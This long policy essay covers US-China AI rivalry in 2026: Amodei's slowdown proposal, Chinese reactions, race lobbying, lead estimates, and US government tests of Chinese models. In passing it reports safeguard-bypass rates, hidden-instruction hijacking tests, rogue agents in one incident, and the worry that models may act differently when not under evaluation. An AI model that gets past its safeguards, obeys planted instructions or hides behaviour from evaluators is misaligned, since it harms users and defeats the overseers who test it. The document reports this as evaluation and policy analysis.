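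When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

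Trump's tone then softened. He and Xi agreed at their summit ten days later to set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

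These remarks are less contradictory than they look, because Trump never dropped the condition about China. He has also never said how far behind would be too far, so he could use the condition to accept or reject almost any rule. He gave up little by changing his tone. Companies may eventually face consequences for breaking the voluntary accord, if outsiders can see which ones do.

### Russia: foreign models as the danger

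In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. His view of the danger has changed little since. At a Moscow conference three weeks after the Bletchley summit, he complained that Western search engines and AI models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and he called foreign dominance of the Russian market unacceptable. Pomozova and Litvak recount that he wanted traditional culture to guide technology and mentioned Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov. In November 2025 he described dependence on foreign language models as a threat to Russia's sovereignty, including sovereignty over its values.

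Restrictions based on Russia's warnings about American bias in AI models would mostly limit American companies and give Russian developers a protected market. The worry has some basis, since a model trained mainly on American text is likely to pick up American assumptions. But Putin's government also censors the news and has its own reasons for wanting to control what Russians read.

The Russian government openly opposes limits aimed at other AI dangers. When people called for a moratorium on powerful AI in 2023, Putin replied that nobody could prohibit technological development and proposed making Russia one of the world's most welcoming places for it. Under Russia's national AI strategy, revised in 2024, ethical norms should not slow the development or use of AI. Pomozova and Litvak would like Russia to lead on AI ethics but find its regulation so far "unimpressive" and late.

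Russia opposes a moratorium on AI although it is far behind, whereas the Soviet Union demanded a ban on atomic weapons when it was behind in 1946. The positions probably differ because Gromyko's ban would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in existence and closed the gap at once. A pause in AI would let the leaders keep their existing models and stop everyone else from catching up.

Russian state media contributed little of their own to the argument over Amodei's essay. Sputnik, the Russian government's news outlet for foreign audiences, published *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) and *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) a week apart. Both are reprints from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They fit Russia's position, though two reprints don't amount to a policy. Russia loses nothing by joining a complaint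 about American dominance, because it has no leading AI company that a slowdown or a chip ban would hurt much more than existing sanctions do.

### The dispute over Amodei's essay

Others in the industry asked for a slowdown in 2026 before Amodei did. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks their letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and an option to slow it down is a good way to handle the danger. In early September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew a large audience with posts about how fast AI was accelerating. Amodei's essay appeared four days later, on 12 September.

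Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thought an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

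In the same essay he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

Amodei joins the two demands because he treats the American lead as the time available for caution. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, Chinese developers will pull ahead and run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if China avoids those risks, he expects it to be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Two critics quote the passage, Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and Bauschard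 (2026) in *The Race to What?*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. They can spend up to nine months on safety work before a Chinese laboratory that doesn't slow down catches up. If chip controls extend the lead to eighteen months, the Americans have twice as long. On this reasoning, someone who sincerely wants a slowdown should also want the controls. The Chinese government sees the argument differently, because all the extra time comes from delaying China.

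Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops large models, soon said they agreed with Amodei. Their support committed them to little, since neither had to stop anything until his competitors did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf makes this point even while assuming that Amodei's concern is genuine, because he mainly objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

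China responded within two days. On 13 September the Global Times published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety as cover for holding China back. The next day the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan reported, and the foreign ministry made its remark about fear-mongering. Chinese officials were right that one half of the essay matched what Washington was already doing. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Amodei cited the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the danger of a Chinese lead. But the essay was a personal one, not American policy, and Trump had just dismissed it.

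Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the state news agency's English report on the foreign ministry's answer, omits that half. It says that Amodei had asked companies to slow down amid fears of misuse, and that Musk and Altman agreed. Someone who read only this report would think the ministry had denounced a call for caution. Xinhua may have left that half out just for brevity, but it was the best explanation for China's anger.

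The Global Times editorial also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. It therefore treated loss of control as a real danger, and its complaint was about who gets to respond to it. In The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, said Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while denying China the computing power it would need to take part.

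By the week of the summit, the Global Times had widened its theory. Chinese experts told the newspaper that "slow down" and "no moratorium" were both ways of containing China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. If slowing down and refusing to slow down are both containment, nothing Americans say about the speed of AI could be evidence against the theory.

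Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, made a testable prediction that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. In late November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed speed limits set by law. Letting evaluators in is a burden, but a company can do it without slowing down.

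### Was the chip demand a joker clause?

The essay's critics in China described something very like a joker clause. The essay pairs an attractive offer, a slowdown that would make everyone safer, with a demand that Beijing could never welcome. The closest Cold War example is the veto clause in the Baruch Plan.

| Question | Baruch's veto clause, 1946 | Amodei's chip demand, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree to it? | The Soviet Union | Only the US government |
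| Did the stated aim require it? | Hardly, since other states could already act against a violator | Yes, if the American lead is the only time available; less so if China would slow down too |
| Was it new? | Yes, Baruch added it to the consultants' plan | No, Anthropic had argued for chip controls before |
| Who used it in public? | The Americans, to show that Moscow opposed control | The Chinese, to discredit the call for a slowdown |

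The chip demand isn't a joker on the strict definition, because a joker works by making the rival refuse, and China has no say over whether the United States sells it chips. Amodei also didn't need to invent the demand for the occasion. Anthropic had already argued in May 2026 that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese laboratories back, and that they stayed close through loopholes in the export rules and by distilling American models. The demand helped Amodei's opponents more than it helped him, because they could attack the essay without saying whether AI was dangerous.

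The essay is closer to the Baruch Plan's order of steps, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the end. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to throttle China to bring about a slowdown on both sides. Amodei has not offered to trade away export controls. In November he applauded the new hotline but still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

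That makes it easy to predict that China would refuse Amodei's third step, but it doesn't show that he wants China to refuse. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down, and he thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for biological weapons. An offer to relax the controls in return for a Chinese slowdown that inspectors could check would be good evidence that he was serious about the third step. The Americans did something similar in 1959, when they gave up their condition about bomb material to get a test ban.

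The case against combining a slowdown with chip controls doesn't depend on Dario Amodei's motives. Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasts, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, chip controls gain months and may prevent an agreement that could gain years. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. A pause would be a credible signal because a government that only wanted to hold China back would be giving up the lead it was trying to protect. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

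Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises two other problems. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. And Chinese leaders who expected an overwhelming American lead might act before it was complete, for instance against Taiwan. Amodei could fairly answer the first objection, since he considers both that Chinese developers might lose control and that they might keep it. The second is harder to answer, because the extra months a lead provides are worth much less if it frightens Chinese leaders into a conflict.

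Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about whether China would keep an agreement and whether anyone could verify that it had. If a verifiable agreement is unlikely, the US lead over China is the only time available to make AI safe, and Amodei's position makes sense. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. The standards committee's 2024 framework suggests that at least some of them do.

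### Who defines the risk

Dong's article, published in the state newspaper China Daily a year before the dispute, gives a more general account of why warnings fail to produce cooperation. Governments traditionally identify a danger and then design rules for it. Dong argues that with AI, nobody can prove whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something nobody has thought of, so governments and companies start with the rules they want and then look for a danger that would justify them. In this account, whoever gets their definition of the danger accepted as scientific consensus gains power over markets, technical standards and perhaps the world order.

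Dong argues that governments and companies all describe AI risk in ways that serve their own interests. In this account, the United States talks about existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthiness because it already has expertise in regulating data. China's talk of a public good challenges Western dominance. OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise the kinds of safety work they are good at. Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers the Global Times consulted about Amodei, made a related point when he said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation.

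Dong's theory explains much, including why China put export controls into a document about safety. But the American example fits the Biden administration better than the Trump administration, which was in office when Dong wrote. By September 2025, Trump's officials had removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and told other countries to stop worrying about AI risk. If defining catastrophic risk gives a government so much power, it is odd that they gave it up. Perhaps they decided that freedom from regulation was worth more to American companies. In that case, definitions still serve interests, but less predictably than the theory suggests.

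Dong also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout anyone can measure. The contrast is sound, but the Americans and Soviets still wrote proposals for public effect. In 1946 they argued over who should give up what first, which didn't depend on disagreement about the bomb's dangers. Better agreement on the dangers of AI might therefore help less than one would hope.

Knowing who gains from a definition of risk doesn't tell us whether the danger exists. Dong partly accepts this, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and still wants solid technical research and practical safeguards. But the article gives readers no way to tell an exaggerated risk from one that somebody merely finds useful. Dong advises the public to develop "risk immunity" by looking for the interests behind each warning. A person who did only that would treat true and false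 warnings from an interested party alike.

Some of the evidence can be checked without trusting either Amodei or his critics. He based much of his alarm on the rogue agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August, more than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. The foreign ministry's answer did not mention the incident.

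## Claims that the rival is ahead or that its technology is unsafe

Amodei used the danger of a Chinese lead to argue for chip controls alongside a slowdown. Other Americans use the same danger to argue against slowing down at all. They accept that AI may be dangerous, but think it would be far more dangerous if a hostile government had the most advanced systems. They argue that a safety rule binds only the country that passes it, so it gives the rival time to catch up and may leave the cautious country worse off.

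A government urged to pause AI development for safety checks can reply that people would then have to rely on its rival's technology, which is less safe. This may be true, but the government would say it however safe its own technology was, and the argument works better the more people fear AI. Any evidence that AI is powerful and hard to control can therefore become a reason to build it faster, so that China doesn't have it first. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

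Whether the argument is sound depends largely on how close the rival is, and American officials and politicians have been badly wrong about that before.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. US intelligence agencies had no reliable way to count such missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build. In December 1957 they expected up to 10 prototypes by the middle of 1959. In August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians soon treated these estimates of what was possible as forecasts and raised them. Senator Stuart Symington predicted 3,000 Soviet missiles within three years.

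In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite. By September 1961 analysts had enough photographs to replace earlier guesses, and they estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Historians now think about four were operational. The United States had several dozen, so the missile gap was in its favour.

Many people had gained from the error. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy argued for lower ones. Symington was a former Air Force secretary, and one of his sources was a former assistant who had become a vice president of Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev gained too, because he could frighten the West with missiles he didn't have.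 In 1959 he boasted that a single factory had produced 250 rockets in a year.

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because U-2 spy planes had found no missile fields in the Soviet Union, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. The flights had covered only a small part of the country, so an analyst could still honestly worry about the rest.

In March 1961, six months before the corrected estimate, Kennedy asked Congress for faster production of Polaris missile submarines and double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters privately in February that he saw no gap. The correction came too late to inform Kennedy's first decisions, and the build-up continued after it. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The supposed gap wasn't the only reason for the build-up, since Kennedy also wanted weapons that could survive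 a surprise attack.

### The AI race in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the equivalent argument about AI through a decade of lobbying. The publication discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI risk and has close links with Anthropic. The article's examples are mostly public documents that anyone can check. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, adds more examples.

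| When | Who | The claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AI as capable as people | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors | No restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
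| 2024 | A campaign website paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its filing on Trump's AI action plan | The Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Fewer copyright limits on training data, faster building of data centres and more government use of AI |
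| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State laws would let China "surge ahead" | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| 2025 | Supporters of a moratorium in Congress | The United States would lose the race without it | A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI |

An official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's filing mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including copyright, which has little to do with national defence. Companies also used the argument to seek military business. Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress and the public about China while seeking Pentagon work. They won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively, though they might have won them without the warnings.

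Invoking China has been less effective than Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, suggested when she told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it regulated models by their size rather than their use. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

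People also reach opposite conclusions about policy from the race. Anthropic and Biden's officials concluded that the United States should withhold chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, concluded that the United States should sell more of them, so that the world would depend on American technology. Either policy could be right, but the race alone gives very little reason to choose one over the other.

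Abiri argues that a country gains by dropping safety rules only if its lead lasts, the rules slow its companies down, and the extra speed makes it safer on balance. Abiri thinks all three conditions fail, and cites how quickly Chinese models catch up as evidence that leads don't last. The same evidence also supports the case for dropping the rules, since a country whose rival catches up within months has less time for caution.

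The argument also assumes that China is racing for the same thing. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan doesn't mention human-level AI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also judge, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Published plans are weak evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, have said they want to build human-level AI. But talk of a race may help start one. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

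### The gap claimed and the gap measured

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the older American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, does this for general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, does the same for hacking. Government estimates come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the gap as a percentage instead, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report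 shows* (2026) gives the figure.

| Who measured | What they compared | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best US and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | Its V4 Pro model, April 2026 | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | The same model | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking ability of V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
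| Barry | Hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | The best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

Stanford's figure suggests near equality, and the report says the distance has "closed almost completely". The percentage appears to come, as in the previous year's edition, from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes produce ratings like those of chess players. The scale has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage difference between ratings has no clear meaning. If the better model had a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7% would mean that voters preferred it about 56% of the time. Many people also vote on everyday questions that both models answer well.

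These measurements put China close behind, not ahead. Claiming that China is ahead is therefore a much smaller error than the one in 1961, when the high forecast was 500 Soviet missiles and the true number was about four. The AI figures are also easier to check, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and anyone can download and test them. Nobody outside the companies can test unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer or shorter than the measurements show.

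Because the lead is around seven months, it also matters how much delay each rule would cause. A requirement to spend six weeks testing a model before release would use up less than a quarter of the lead, even if Chinese developers tested nothing. Opponents of SB 1047 needed to show that its tests would take far longer than that, or that many such rules would add up, and the slogan about China taking the lead was not evidence of either.

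### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, two months after Trump's action plan. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was also making a sales argument, since his department both oversees CAISI and promotes American exports.

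In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the American leaders. It then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. (Z.ai is Zhipu's name abroad.) These are some scores from the two reports, as percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | GPT-5.5 (US) |
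|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |

To combine such scores, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro almost always solves, both models look nearly perfect,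 so the easy tests show hardly any gap. A single ability score can't show that a model is better at some things than at others. For example, V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics, though Opus has the higher overall score.

CAISI wrote PortBench, one of the tests where the gap is wide, and keeps it private, so a Chinese critic could object to the result. Keeping a test private stops developers from training their models on the answers, but outsiders have to trust CAISI. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to make sure it was running the model properly. The gap is also wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The Chinese developers' claims need checking too. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.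 Chinese companies that claim equality may win customers, but they also give American lobbyists evidence that the race is close, much as Khrushchev's boasts once helped the US Air Force.

CAISI's safety results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. Testers tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking the model by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it read, and none worked. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused requests to build working attacks on flawed software when testers didn't say they meant harm. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. An agency that only wanted to damage Chinese companies would have had little reason to publish the good results.

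In July the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On another test it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

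### Did American models face the same tests?

CAISI gave American models the same tests and published their scores beside the Chinese ones. The American models showed more dangerous hacking ability on a test of building attacks from known flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, scored 57%. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this test to measure their full ability.

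When CAISI compared safeguards, it left those on the American models switched on. This favours the American models but is reasonable, since ordinary customers can't switch them off, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. American open-weight models are a fairer comparison because their safeguards can also be removed, and CAISI included one in its first DeepSeek report.

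Even so, all the evaluations described above are about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. Late in 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the British institute had published separate reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The later reports give American models' scores but contain no comparable discussion of their failings. The first DeepSeek report also counted how often models, including American ones, repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It had no matching test for narratives that suit Washington, so the American models were unlikely to do badly.

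### The House report of November 2026

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies that build products on Chinese models, including Airbnb, which rents out holiday homes, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) already concluded that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

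On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published findings that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also found that much of China's progress came from copying American models, and that Beijing deliberately supports cheap models to make other countries dependent on them. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash used the models for customer service, coding and stocktaking. The committees' chairmen compared this with the use of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing.

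The committees' strongest claim was that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview, which was five months older. The developer is evidently Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's.

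Others partly confirmed the claim. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, close to the figure that the committees rejected. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. The difference between a five-month and a seven-month lead matters less than whether anyone used the time to repair vulnerable software.

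The committees' finding that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect" is harder to test. It could be true, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But if a good test result can't count in a model's favour, a Chinese company can't clear itself, and the same suspicion would apply to an American model. Outsiders also can't check the report's classified annex.

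The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American programme to build open-weight models. The ban would help American developers, but it could also be a sensible way to protect government data. The programme would carry a risk that the committees themselves warn about. They say attackers can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars because its weights are public, and the same would be true of an equally capable American open-weight model.

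### Chinese claims about American technology

Official Chinese warnings about American AI usually come with less evidence. In February 2023 China Daily, a state newspaper, warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation. The newspaper offered no test comparing ChatGPT with a Chinese model. Chinese rules require domestic chatbots to uphold the Chinese government's political values.

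In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip that might let outsiders track or disable it. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain if customers became nervous. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. The worry had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location. But the regulator published no technical evidence, so nobody outside it could check the accusation. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat many of CAISI's tests.

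Chinese researchers have been more even-handed than Chinese officials. Also in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of American and Chinese models together, for dangers such as hacking, deception and self-replication. It concluded that none had crossed its most serious "red lines" and didn't single out the American models as unsafe, so the results were of little use for discrediting them.

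### When the warning is right

Warnings about a rival's lead have sometimes been right, and governments have sometimes underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken by a rival as one of three serious dangers of an AI race, along with war and the loss of human control over AI. They don't recommend going faster in response, because racing makes the other two dangers worse and doesn't guarantee victory. They add that because AI is hard to measure, two governments could each believe they were ahead, or fear they were about to fall behind. An error like the missile gap could then make a crisis more dangerous as well as waste money.

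A test can also be sound even if the agency that ran it wanted a particular result. For example, Americans weren't the only ones to warn about the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.ai, said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That could be partly advertising, since a model that is good at finding flaws is also useful to security teams. But Irregular and the American and British institutes have all found that Chinese open-weight models can carry out serious attacks. The House committees add that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. That shows criminals misusing an available model, but it isn't evidence that Beijing hid anything in it.

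Weak safeguards in a Chinese model are a reason to require good ones, but the race argument recommends the opposite. An American law could make American developers test for the failures that CAISI found in GLM-5.2. Opponents of such a law are right that it couldn't make Z.ai do the same. But dealing with the danger they describe would take a Chinese rule or an agreement with China, and building American models faster wouldn't remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

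## Covert Chinese campaigns on AI in the United States and the claims built on them

Talk of a race with China also affects Americans whose complaints about AI have nothing to do with China. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city, and many people don't want one nearby. In the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 data centre projects worth more than $130 billion, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Someone who thinks the United States must build quickly to stay ahead of China may see these groups as helping China. During 2026, a growing number of investors and politicians claimed that Beijing was supporting the groups.

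Those who blamed Beijing for opposition to American data centres had some evidence, because Chinese operators did run fake accounts that criticised the centres. But they also had to show that Americans saw these campaigns and changed their views or behaviour as a result. They mostly had evidence only that the campaigns existed.

### Two groups of ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a campaign. On 10 June, OpenAI announced that it had closed two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and usually asked for answers in English.

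OpenAI named one group the "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked for short comments and images claiming that AI was raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They wanted comic strips based on a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand peaks. The comments were to argue that data centres had pushed up these payments and that households would end up paying for them. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories and tags such as #capacityauction and, despite the message, #datacentersuccess.

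OpenAI thought the operators probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They had asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, test topics on different audiences, buy advertisements and keep spare accounts in case Facebook noticed them. Their work went beyond data centres. They asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, which ChatGPT refused to write, and they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer there to talk about America's failings.

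The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments that attacked American trade and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out China and Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes one cartoon in which Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled "Global Future". One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a website with coordinated comments. The operators wrote about protests and petitioners in the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. The group also seemed to belong to a wider network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked its users' data.

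Very few people saw this activity, and most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put it in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread to a wider audience. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations and devised the scale, told reporters.

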